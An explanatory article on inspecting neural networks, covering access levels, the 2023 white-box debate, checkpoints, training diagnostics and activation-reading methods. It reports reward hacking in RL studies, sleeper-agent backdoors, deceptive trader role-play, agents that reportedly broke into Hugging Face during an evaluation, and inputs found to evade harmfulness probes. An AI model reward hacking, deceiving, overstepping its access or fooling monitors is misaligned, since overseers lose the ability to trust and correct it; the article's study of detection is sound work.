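# Inspecting the Inside of Neural Networks During Training and Evaluation

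## What is visible in a neural network, and what "black box" means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Programmers write the arithmetic and the procedure that adjusts these numbers, but they do not choose the values, which the procedure produces by running over many examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

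Researchers can find out what a neural network will do by testing it from outside, which means sending it inputs and judging the outputs, or by inspecting it. To inspect a network, they read its parameters, record the intermediate values while it runs, and change some of those values to see the effect. They can do this during training as well as afterwards. Trying to explain a network from such readings is called interpretability. People still call networks black boxes, and they mean at least three different things by it.

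### A network with six numbers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and puts zero in place of a negative total:

- h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −1·x₁ + 1·x₂)
- y = 2·h₁ − 1·h₂

The six multipliers are the parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the trained network runs. The layout is the architecture, which a designer specifies before training starts. It consists of which unit feeds which and the rule about negative totals. The values of h₁ and h₂ for a particular input are the activations. With the same parameters, the input (1, 2) gives activations of 2 and 1 and an output of 3, while (2, 1) gives activations of 2.5 and 0 and an output of 5.

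If a training example has the target output 2 for the input (1, 2) and the network gives 3, the error, defined as half the squared difference, is ½. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the error grows as that parameter grows. Backpropagation calculates these rates backwards from the output. The error grows at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1 for each unit of output, so the weight on h₁ has the gradient 1 × 2 = 2 and the weight on h₂ has 1 × 1 = 1. For each weight one layer back, the gradient is the same output rate times the unit's output weight times the input, which gives 2 and 4 for the first unit and −1 and −2 for the second.

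Gradient descent, the standard training method, then moves every parameter a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the hidden weights become 0.98, 0.46, −0.99 and 1.02, and the output weights become 1.98 and −1.01. The output for (1, 2) drops from 3 to about 2.70. A real training run consists of a very large number of training steps like this one.

Before the step, for inputs that are not negative, the network computed twice the first input plus the smaller of the two inputs. A reader can check this on the two examples above, but the six numbers don't show it directly. Someone has to do the algebra and notice that the second unit switches on only when x₂ is larger than x₁ and then subtracts the excess. In a trained network, this kind of organisation is the learned structure, which training produces inside a fixed architecture. Finding it here takes a minute, but nobody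 knows how to do the equivalent in full for a network with billions of weights.

### Who can see what

Software testers and security researchers use box colours, such as black and white, to describe how much of a system an examiner can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies this scale to AI systems and adds two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

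| Access | What the examiner can do | In the six-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Send (1, 2) and get 3 |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind an output | Also learn that h₂ was 1 |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the internals indirectly, without being able to copy the parameters | Compute gradients and alter weights, but not take the six numbers away |
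| White-box | Read and alter parameters, activations and gradients, and train the model further | Hold all six numbers |
| Outside-the-box | Consult code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Learn that the training example was (1, 2) with the answer 2 |

Outside-the-box information is separate from access to the model. An examiner may have every weight but know nothing about the training data, or have read all the documents but never used the model. Many techniques require a particular level of access. With black-box access, an examiner can run test sets, write attacks by hand, or use a program to search by trial and error for inputs that produce bad outputs. Using gradients to guide that search requires at least de facto white-box access, as does further training meant to bring out a hidden capability.

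On this scale, "black box" describes the examiner's access to the network rather than the network itself. The same chatbot is a white box to the company that trained it and a black box to a customer. Casper and colleagues, who argue for giving auditors more access, reported that the voluntary outside audits publicly known by January 2024 were done with black-box access and limited documentation.

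### Unreadable, unexplained, unpredictable

In everyday speech the phrase covers more than access, and a good deal of argument comes from sliding between its senses.

Sometimes "black box" means that nobody can read the internals. This is roughly true of a living brain, but the developer of an artificial network can read its internals. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internals of networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons. A computer scientist, he said, can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, which he called "an embarrassment of data".

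He then said that the challenge is making sense of it all. Here "black box" has a different meaning, which is that people can read the numbers but nobody can say what they do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

The phrase can also mean that a system's behaviour will surprise people who do understand how it works. This sense is the least discussed, and probably matters most to somebody deciding whether to release a model. It applies to ordinary software, where programmers who wrote every line can usually explain a fault soon after it appears but did not foresee it. Running a network shows what it does with any single input, but not what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, and Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to build a complete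 picture from queries alone. Barez and colleagues also list not knowing how systems will behave in unfamiliar situations separately from not understanding how they work.

A network can therefore be readable but unexplained, or partly explained but still unpredictable, so showing that one complaint is false doesn't show that the others are.

### The white-box debate of 2023

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether governments should pause AI development. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause, partly because she thought alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want, is easier than pessimists believe. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) called networks white boxes "in the sense that we have full read-write access to their internals." She wrote that they are a special type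 of computer program, and that people can analyse and manipulate programs however they want "at essentially no cost".

Belrose contrasted neural networks with human brains. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections between them. Scans such as EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of the activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents therefore have to shape children from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and sometimes get the opposite of what they wanted. A developer, by contrast, can use backpropagation to adjust every weight in a network in the direction that improves performance. Belrose also argued that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because all of a system's "thoughts" enter into the calculation. She said a secret plan to kill people would tend to disappear in training, because gradient descent favours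 the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan would not improve performance.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who was weakly against a pause, objected the same day in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. He wrote that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that interpretability researchers spend months on a single project. He compared the situation to walking past a dumpster that holds a suitcase full of money. A passer-by "can" take the suitcase for free, but doesn't know it is there.

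Belrose answered that it is running a gradient-based optimiser that takes almost no resources, and that this is enough for "good-enough alignment". She described interpretability, her own job, as icing on the cake. Byrnes then offered his better-known comparison, in which a random software engineer gets a one-terabyte compiled program, can run, step through and decompile it at will, and is asked whether it is closer to a white box or a black box. He predicted that most would say black.

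Belrose's reply the next day was based on differentiability, the property that makes gradients available. She granted that the terabyte program is white-box only "in a minimal sense". Changing what it does would take decompiling and a lot of analysis, and Rice's theorem limits what anyone can prove about it. The theorem holds that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. She said a trillion network weights are different because she can fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) until the network does what she wants. If she suspected that something nasty survived underneath, she could train a new network on text generated by the fine-tuned one, though she conceded that this takes a lot of computing.

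Byrnes thought this changed the subject. He argued that how easily a system can be shaped has little to do with how well it is understood. A black box can have many knobs on the outside that change its behaviour and still be a black box. An old thermostat with a bimetallic strip and a broken dial can do only one thing, yet anybody can understand it after thirty seconds of explanation.

The six-weight network supports his point. The training step above improved the answer for (1, 2), and nobody needed to know the description "the smaller of the two" to carry it out. The same step also unintentionally moved the output for (2, 1) from 5 to about 4.79, and the description no longer fits. Gradient descent uses the network's internals, but a person can run it without reading or understanding them.

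This does not refute Belrose's larger claim, because she never based it on understanding. Elsewhere in the same thread she said that whether a model keeps pursuing a goal in new situations is a question about how networks generalise, and that she found the evidence from language models encouraging. She may be right, but this version of the white-box argument hardly involves inspection by people. An optimiser adjusts the network's internals, but somebody still has to test the resulting model or find a way to read it to learn whether it behaves well in new situations.

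In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, published in December, Byrnes (2023) asked everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", which different fields define differently. He offered two statements instead that he hoped both camps could accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view any or all of its weights and activations and can perform gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even to a mouse. The second is that if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying way why it did not output "banana", whereas aircraft designers and Linux kernel programmers can usually answer similar questions about their own products quickly. Byrnes added that neither statement by itself should make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

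The estimate of "decades" was an early guess. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that researchers became able to extract features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. Features are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties. They still describe the interpretability gap as open in 2026.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Several years before that exchange, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much complete access helps with a machine that is already understood. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and recovered the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulator gives the voltage on every wire and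 the state of every transistor, producing roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

Jonas and Kording began by removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders and are not specific to one game, so Jonas and Kording called the finding "grossly misleading".

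Recording gave similar results. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five shown in the study have no direct connection with that brightness. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered real variables, including the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Even so, Jonas and Kording judged that their results "stayed well short" of the standard they had set, which was the understanding a student of electrical engineering has of the chip. Such a student knows that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few registers, and repeats.

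The result has limits. The chip was only starting up the games, and Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. They used the games anyway, partly because neuroscientists cannot load custom code into an animal. Researchers can give an artificial network any input, so they can avoid part of this problem. But the chip was easier to study in another respect, because a small team designed it with modules that have names and defined functions. There is no guarantee that a trained network is organized in a similar way.

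Access to the chip's wiring made the simulator possible, and removing parts identified some that the games cannot start without. But this access did not yield an account of the computation good enough to predict what the chip would do with a fourth game. The obvious way to find out is still to load the game and watch. Developers of neural networks are in much the same position when they have to decide whether a model is safe to use. Can inspecting the inside of a network replace testing it from outside, only add to such tests, or do neither?

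## Pausing a training run and testing the saved model

Developers face that question long before a network is finished. Between training steps, the network is a set of stored numbers, so an engineer can stop the run, copy the numbers and test the copy. Pausing the training of a small network can take one click. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a browser tool that has play, pause and stop buttons and shows the weights before and after each update. The networks it handles are small enough to draw on a screen. A large run spreads its numbers over hundreds of processors, and restarting it as if nothing had happened is much harder than stopping it.

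### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network at one point in training. An examiner needs only the parameters and the architecture to test the copy, but an engineer needs everything in the table below to continue the run as it would have gone. The last row applies to reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

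| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | There is no network to continue |
| Optimiser state: running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter | The first steps after the restart have the wrong size |
| Schedule: the step count and the current learning rate | The step size jumps |
| Random state: where the random-number generators stand | Shuffling and sampling take a different course |
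| Position in the data | The network sees some examples twice and others never |
| Environments and unfinished episodes | Half-finished attempts vanish, and because long attempts are the likeliest to be unfinished, the run learns from too many short ones |

The optimiser state is easy to underrate. Many language models train with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent. For each parameter w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

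- m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
- v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
- w ← w − η·m/√v

Here η is the learning rate. The formulas leave out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so the parameter barely moves. Restoring the weights but starting with empty averages loses this history. On the first step after such a restart, the correction makes m/√v equal to 1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the full learning rate. The gradients in the six-weight network ran from −2 to 4, but Adam with empty averages and a learning rate of 0.01 would move all six weights by 0.01.

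Adam's two averages take up most of the disk space. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights fill 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Engineers usually keep a 32-bit copy as well, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register small changes. In the common bfloat16 format, for example, 1 plus 0.001 rounds back to 1. The 32-bit copy takes 28 GB, and the two averages, also at 32 bits, take 28 GB each. A checkpoint for testing therefore takes 14 GB, and a checkpoint for resuming training takes about 84 GB more. A hundred checkpoints take 1.4 TB if they are only for testing and 9.8 TB if they are for resuming. Engineers don't have to save the gradients if they pause between steps, since the next step calculates new ones.

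Saving a larger model also takes coordination, because its parts are split across many processors and a usable checkpoint has to gather all of them from the same step. *Kimi K2*, a 2025 report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model of that name, describes a network of 1.04 trillion parameters. The 16-bit weights and the 32-bit buffers that collect gradients take about 6 TB of memory, spread over a group of 256 processors.

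Resuming from even a complete checkpoint may not reproduce the original run exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a varying order and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. To check a restart, engineers can let the original run continue a few hundred steps past the checkpoint, resume separately from the checkpoint, and compare the two runs' curves of the loss, the error that training reduces.

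Testing the copy does not disturb the original. A team can give it the same test questions as a finished model, attack it, or train it further to see what comes out. A checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to score below what the same network would reach after a short cool-down, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end and models usually improve as the steps shrink.

Developers can still learn about the finished model by testing checkpoints. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study training itself as well as the model it produces. They cite earlier work in which intermediate checkpoints were better predictors of what the final model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. A developer who sees a model start to memorise sensitive text could change the training data before the memorisation sets in.

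### Stopping inside a forward pass

An examiner can also pause a network partway through a single calculation. PyTorch and similar software libraries let the examiner attach a short function, called a hook, to one component. When the component finishes its part of the forward pass (the calculation from input to output), the library runs the hook on the result. The hook can copy the result or replace it with a different one, which the rest of the forward pass then uses. The calculation waits while the hook runs, and the length of the wait doesn't affect the output.

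In the six-weight network, a hook on h₂ receives the value 1 when the input is (1, 2). If the hook returns 0 instead, the output changes from 3 to 4. This is a minimal causal intervention, in which the examiner changes one internal value and sees what depends on it. A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so an examiner can also stop it between tokens and resume later from the saved text.

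Pausing is harder when the model is an agent that uses tools to run commands, send messages or edit files. Pausing stops the model but not the systems it has been acting on. Its emails have already arrived, its login may expire, and any server it started keeps running. Going back to an earlier checkpoint does not recall the emails. Developers can train agents inside virtual machines and save those together with the model, but this works only if the agents affect nothing outside the virtual machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training, but restoring a saved copy of the agents could not have undone the break-in.

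### Readings from a run in progress

Engineers check whether a training run is going well by logging a few numbers as it proceeds, most of them from inside the network. They rarely stop the run for this.

The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the training step for the six-weight network, the entries were 2, 4, −1, −2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 30, so the norm was about 5.5. The norm often jumps when the loss does, so many training programs clip the gradient, which means they scale it down whenever the norm passes a limit.

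The update-to-weight ratio is the length of a step divided by the norm of the weights. In the example, the step had a length of 0.055 and the six weights had a norm of about 2.9, so the ratio was about 2%. Engineers use a rule of thumb that a healthy ratio is nearer 0.1%. They also log the typical size of the activations in each layer to see whether signals grow or shrink through the network. *Cockpit* (2021) is a debugging tool for training that supplements the loss curve with measurements from inside the run.

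All of these are summaries, so they are quick to store. Paul, Quadir and colleagues write in *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries* that storing the entire state of a network takes longer than the training computations themselves. Their monitor stores the network's predictions, its biases (a constant added to each neuron's total), and one bit per neuron and example that records whether the neuron fired. On a data set about adults' incomes, more than 91% of a network's 224 hidden neurons "oscillated". They treat a high rate of oscillation as a signal to intervene, typically by lowering the learning rate.

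That figure may be less alarming than it sounds. One of their queries counts neurons that switch on and off between successive steps, but another labels a neuron as oscillating if it fires on 10% to 90% of the examples at a single step, as healthy neurons do when they respond to only some inputs.

### Loss spikes and attention scores

The best-known problem of this kind is the loss spike, where the error rises suddenly during a run. In 2022, Google's engineers reported roughly twenty spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, even though they were clipping the gradient. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return at that point.

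The engineers trained on the skipped batches from around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike appeared. They concluded that the spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the parameters. Rewinding was an effective remedy, but they did not identify what about that state caused the spikes.

Moonshot's engineers had a more specific measurement, the largest attention score. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens. A model has many attention heads, and each computes two lists of numbers, a query for one token and a key for another. The score is their dot product divided by the square root of the number of entries in each list. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token that scores 10 points higher than another gets a share about 22,000 times as large.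 When a score is 1,000, a 1% change in the query weights is enough to move it by 10 points, so a small training step can completely change which tokens a head draws on.

In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score quickly passed 1,000. The engineers write that scores this high usually make training unstable, with loss spikes and occasionally divergence. The problem appeared more often with Muon, the newer optimiser they were using, than with a version of Adam.

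Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S of each head after every step. If S exceeds a limit τ, QK-Clip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by √(τ/S). With a limit of 100 and a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, and the same inputs would then give a score of 100. It doesn't change the other heads' weights, because only a few heads had runaway scores.

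During the full 15.5-trillion-token training run of *Kimi K2*, the largest score rose to the ceiling of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through the steps. It then fell into a stable range without further adjustment. The loss curve had no spikes, but without a run of the same size without clipping to compare against, this doesn't prove that clipping prevented them.

Later tests of QK-Clip had mixed results. In *DriveZero* (2026), a self-driving system, QK-Clip with a limit of 1,000 removed loss spikes that appeared without it. But *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) reports that the method was unstable at high learning rates. In *Musec* (2026), a small language model trained with Moonshot's optimiser diverged at the highest of three learning rates.

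A high score does not necessarily indicate a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) includes measurements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model whose largest score is about 4,800. That maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value during further training, and the model did not need clipping, so an alarm set at 1,000 would have been false. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the dangerous pattern as steady growth that leads to gradient spikes, so an engineer has to watch how quickly the score rises as well as how high it is.

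### Forked runs

The PaLM engineers used the same data with different checkpoints. More often, researchers fork a run, which means continuing one checkpoint in two or more branches that differ in one respect and comparing the results. The branches share the same parameters and history up to the fork, so any later difference comes from the change or from chance. Forking also takes far less compute than training each version from the beginning.

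To decide how to teach facts, Moonshot's engineers trained separate copies of an early Kimi K2 checkpoint on the original text ten times, on one rephrased version ten times, or on ten different rephrasings once each. The copies scored 23.76%, 27.39% and 28.94% respectively on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Every copy went through the same material ten times, so the comparison favours varied wording over repetition. Whether the gap of about 1.5 points between the two rephrasing methods means much depends on how much scores would differ between two copies trained the same way.

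In reinforcement learning they can be very far apart. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They collected 325 training runs of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole.

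Even from the same starting model, a different order of problems, number of attempts per problem or learning rate could substantially shift when hacking starts, and so could chance. The researchers ran each of eight training recipes ten times, split the ten runs into two groups of five, and used one group to predict the other's median onset. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, even though both groups used the same recipe. A researcher who runs one branch with a lower learning rate and sees hacking start 20% later therefore has little evidence that the learning rate caused the delay, and needs to repeat each branch several times.

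### Forecasting reward hacking

None of the readings so far would reveal reward hacking, because they can all look normal while the model learns to exploit the reward. The reward is misleading too, since it rises as this happens. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "scissor curve", in which the training reward rises while agreement with an independent check worsens. In one setting that rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

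Other signs can appear one after another. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model trained to answer biomedical questions using searches, with an automatic checker supplying the reward. The reward levelled off at its maximum around step 50. The model's answers got shorter at about step 60, it stopped searching at about step 110, and words from other languages began to appear at about step 140. None of this happened with a checker that gave a more moderate signal. An engineer watching only the reward would have thought the run was succeeding at step 50, but counting words and searches would have exposed the problem by about step 110.

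*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) uses training diagnostics to predict reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second network that learns to imitate human judgements. It sorts the changes between successive checkpoints into four kinds: reward hacking, where the reward rises while quality by outside measures falls; collapse, where both fall; "proxy under-alignment"; and disagreement between particular evaluators. Barez and colleagues report that a model fitted to the diagnostics predicted future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. The diagnostics included the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model had drifted, and how varied its outputs were.

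ROC-AUC measures how well a score ranks cases. A value of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen moment that preceded reward hacking has an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen moment that did not. It does not mean that 82% of alarms are right. Coin-flipping would give 50%, and a perfect predictor would give 100%.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 40 of 1,000 checkpoints precede hacking. An alarm of roughly this quality could catch three quarters of them (30) but also go off wrongly at a quarter of the other 960 (240), so only one alarm in nine would be correct. A measure that ranks checkpoints well can therefore still be a poor trigger for stopping an expensive run, though it might be good enough for choosing which checkpoints to examine by hand.

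Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of hacking before the run began, without looking at any parameters. For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model's attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It learns from ten runs of the smaller model how the sampled outcomes shift those probabilities, then simulates new recipes for the larger model. Its median onset was off by 11.3%, about half the error of the forecast from five real runs. When they used the simulator to choose the problems and their order, training went on 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

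This is strong evidence that outside observation can predict an important change in training. But it comes from a narrow range of conditions, because the new recipes drew on the same pool of problems and the researchers already had detectors for the loopholes.

Reading a model's activations might help where no such detector exists. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, in three model families, an activation-based monitor gives higher scores as the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data increases. But the researchers set those shares themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor could forecast reward hacking from an unknown cause.

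### Limits set in advance

Barez and colleagues combine these methods into a loop for use while training is still under way:

1. Measure a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints. It can be a test score or something internal.
2. Fix in advance the range that is acceptable and what to do if the run leaves it.
3. When that happens, intervene, for example by changing the data or by returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with a different setup.
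4. Test again, to verify that the unwanted capability has gone and does not come back as training continues.

The survey states that "no published system implements this loop end to end at scale", and that existing studies demonstrate individual steps. Kimi K2's clipping comes close for one quantity, the attention score. It measures the score during the training of a trillion-parameter model and responds automatically when the score exceeds 100. But a large attention score is not a capability or a behaviour, and checking whether clipping has lowered it requires no separate test. The survey also credits one method with covering each step during fine-tuning. That method measures movement along directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and steers the model during training to limit the change.

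Developers can set an acceptable range for the loss using scaling laws, which predict a large model's final loss from smaller runs. Biderman and colleagues, citing personal communication, say that laboratories use such predictions to flag problems early in a run, but they know of no clear public account of this. Limits are harder to set for behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that an internal change gives early warning of a change in behaviour are retrospective, meaning that researchers found the signal after training and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. A developer setting a limit beforehand cannot choose the signal that way.

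Interventions can go wrong too. Removing some personal information from training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. The survey cites this result as a reason to test for side effects. Deng and colleagues warn that if developers build a reward-hacking detector into the reward, the model may learn to hack in ways the detector misses.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as a failure if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if correctness drops below half the starting model's rate, which the study treats as a way of hacking the monitor. The researchers train each version several times with different random seeds and report the percentage of runs that fail. They also close the loophole and measure how well the trained model does the intended task, so an intervention cannot score well merely by stopping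 the model from learning.

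## Reading a network's activations

An examiner usually starts with a model's activations, which a hook can copy at any layer. For every token, a language model carries a list of several thousand numbers from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The numbers have no labels, so researchers use four main methods to interpret them.

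| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from examples that people have labelled | Find a weighted sum that separates the labels | A score for one property | Picks up something else that the labelled examples had in common |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of unlabelled text | Rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary | A short list of active features, which somebody still has to name | Has no feature for the concept that matters |
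| Causal intervention | A running network and a guess about one component | Change the component and run the network again | A change in the output, or none | Works by a route that the network doesn't normally use |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations from unlabelled text and two copies of the model | One copy describes the activation in words, and the other rebuilds it from the description | A few paragraphs of prose | Invents details |

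### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. In an invented example, a layer has two units, a and b, and an examiner records their values while the model gives three honest answers and tells three lies. The honest answers produce (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The lies produce (5, 2), (6, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2).

Subtracting the honest average from the lying average gives the direction (4, −1), so the probe's score is 4a − b. The average honest answer scores 5 and the average lie scores 22. The examiner puts the threshold halfway, at 13.5, and all six examples fall on the correct side. A new answer with activations of (4, 1) scores 15, so the probe flags it as a lie.

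In a real model, the sum runs over thousands of numbers, and researchers often fit the weights by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. With 4,000 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore score a probe on examples it wasn't trained on and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

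In April 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a test of this simple method on "sleeper agents" its researchers had trained. These are models with a planted backdoor that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt and then do something harmful, such as writing code with security holes. To build the probe, the researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They did not use the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. Scores along the direction of this difference separated triggered from untriggered cases with a ROC-AUC above 99%. The researchers warned that planting the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not show the same signal.

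Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried probes on more varied cases in February 2025, including a model playing a trader who conceals insider trading. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers, but the researchers judged it too weak to rely on as a defence.

As with the alarms for reward hacking, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. Sending every alarm to a second check with the same error rates would leave 98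 true alarms and about 100 false ones if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, but two probes on the same layer probably make related ones.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the probe. In late 2024, researchers with access to a model's gradients searched for inputs that would elicit harmful answers without triggering harmfulness probes. They could often reduce the detection rate from 100% to 0% while the model still complied about 90% of the time.

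A deception detector's true error rates are even harder to measure. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in late 2025 that the field lacks the labelled examples needed to do so. A model told to lie is following instructions, so the probe may be detecting role-play. If a model makes a false statement unprompted, it may be mistaken. Models trained to lie provide clear labels, but as with the sleeper agents, nobody knows whether deception looks the same inside a model that developed it some other way. Nobody has reliable labels for the most important case, a model that deceives on its own initiative and hides it.

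### Sparse autoencoders

Using a probe also requires deciding in advance what to look for. An examiner with no particular property in mind could inspect neurons one by one, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Some neurons in vision models, for example, fire on both poetry and dice. A common explanation is superposition, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a model representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature is then a direction, and the directions overlap.

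A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes an activation x, calculates a strength for each feature in a dictionary that is usually many times longer than x, and rebuilds x from those strengths:

- f = max(0, E·x + c)
- x̂ = D·f + d
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here E and D are tables of weights, c and d are constants, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

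An SAE whose dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, either from 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1) or from 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Training also favours a strength slightly below 5. Lowering the strength to 4.95 raises the reconstruction error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so an SAE of this kind slightly underestimates the strengths of its features. Many newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths.

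The features are initially identified only by number. A person or another model labels each one after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues list several problems that can arise before labeling, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that split into narrower ones. Training the same SAE again from a different random start can also produce a different set of features, which makes it hard to claim that the dictionary is a property of the model.

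In January 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is plausible because a random network still passes along information about which words are in the text. A feature that fires on the names of weekdays may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. A readable label is weak evidence of what a model has learned unless the same procedure gives worse labels on a random network.

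SAEs can also miss the concept that explains a model's behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in how a reward model scores answers, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes. The SAE they trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that the reward model was biased, which was why the model added the chocolate.

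In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially on kinds of requests absent from training, and it cut back its SAE research. By the end of the year, it was arguing for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers pick a concrete problem, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first, even if that only involves reading the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain the mechanism completely.

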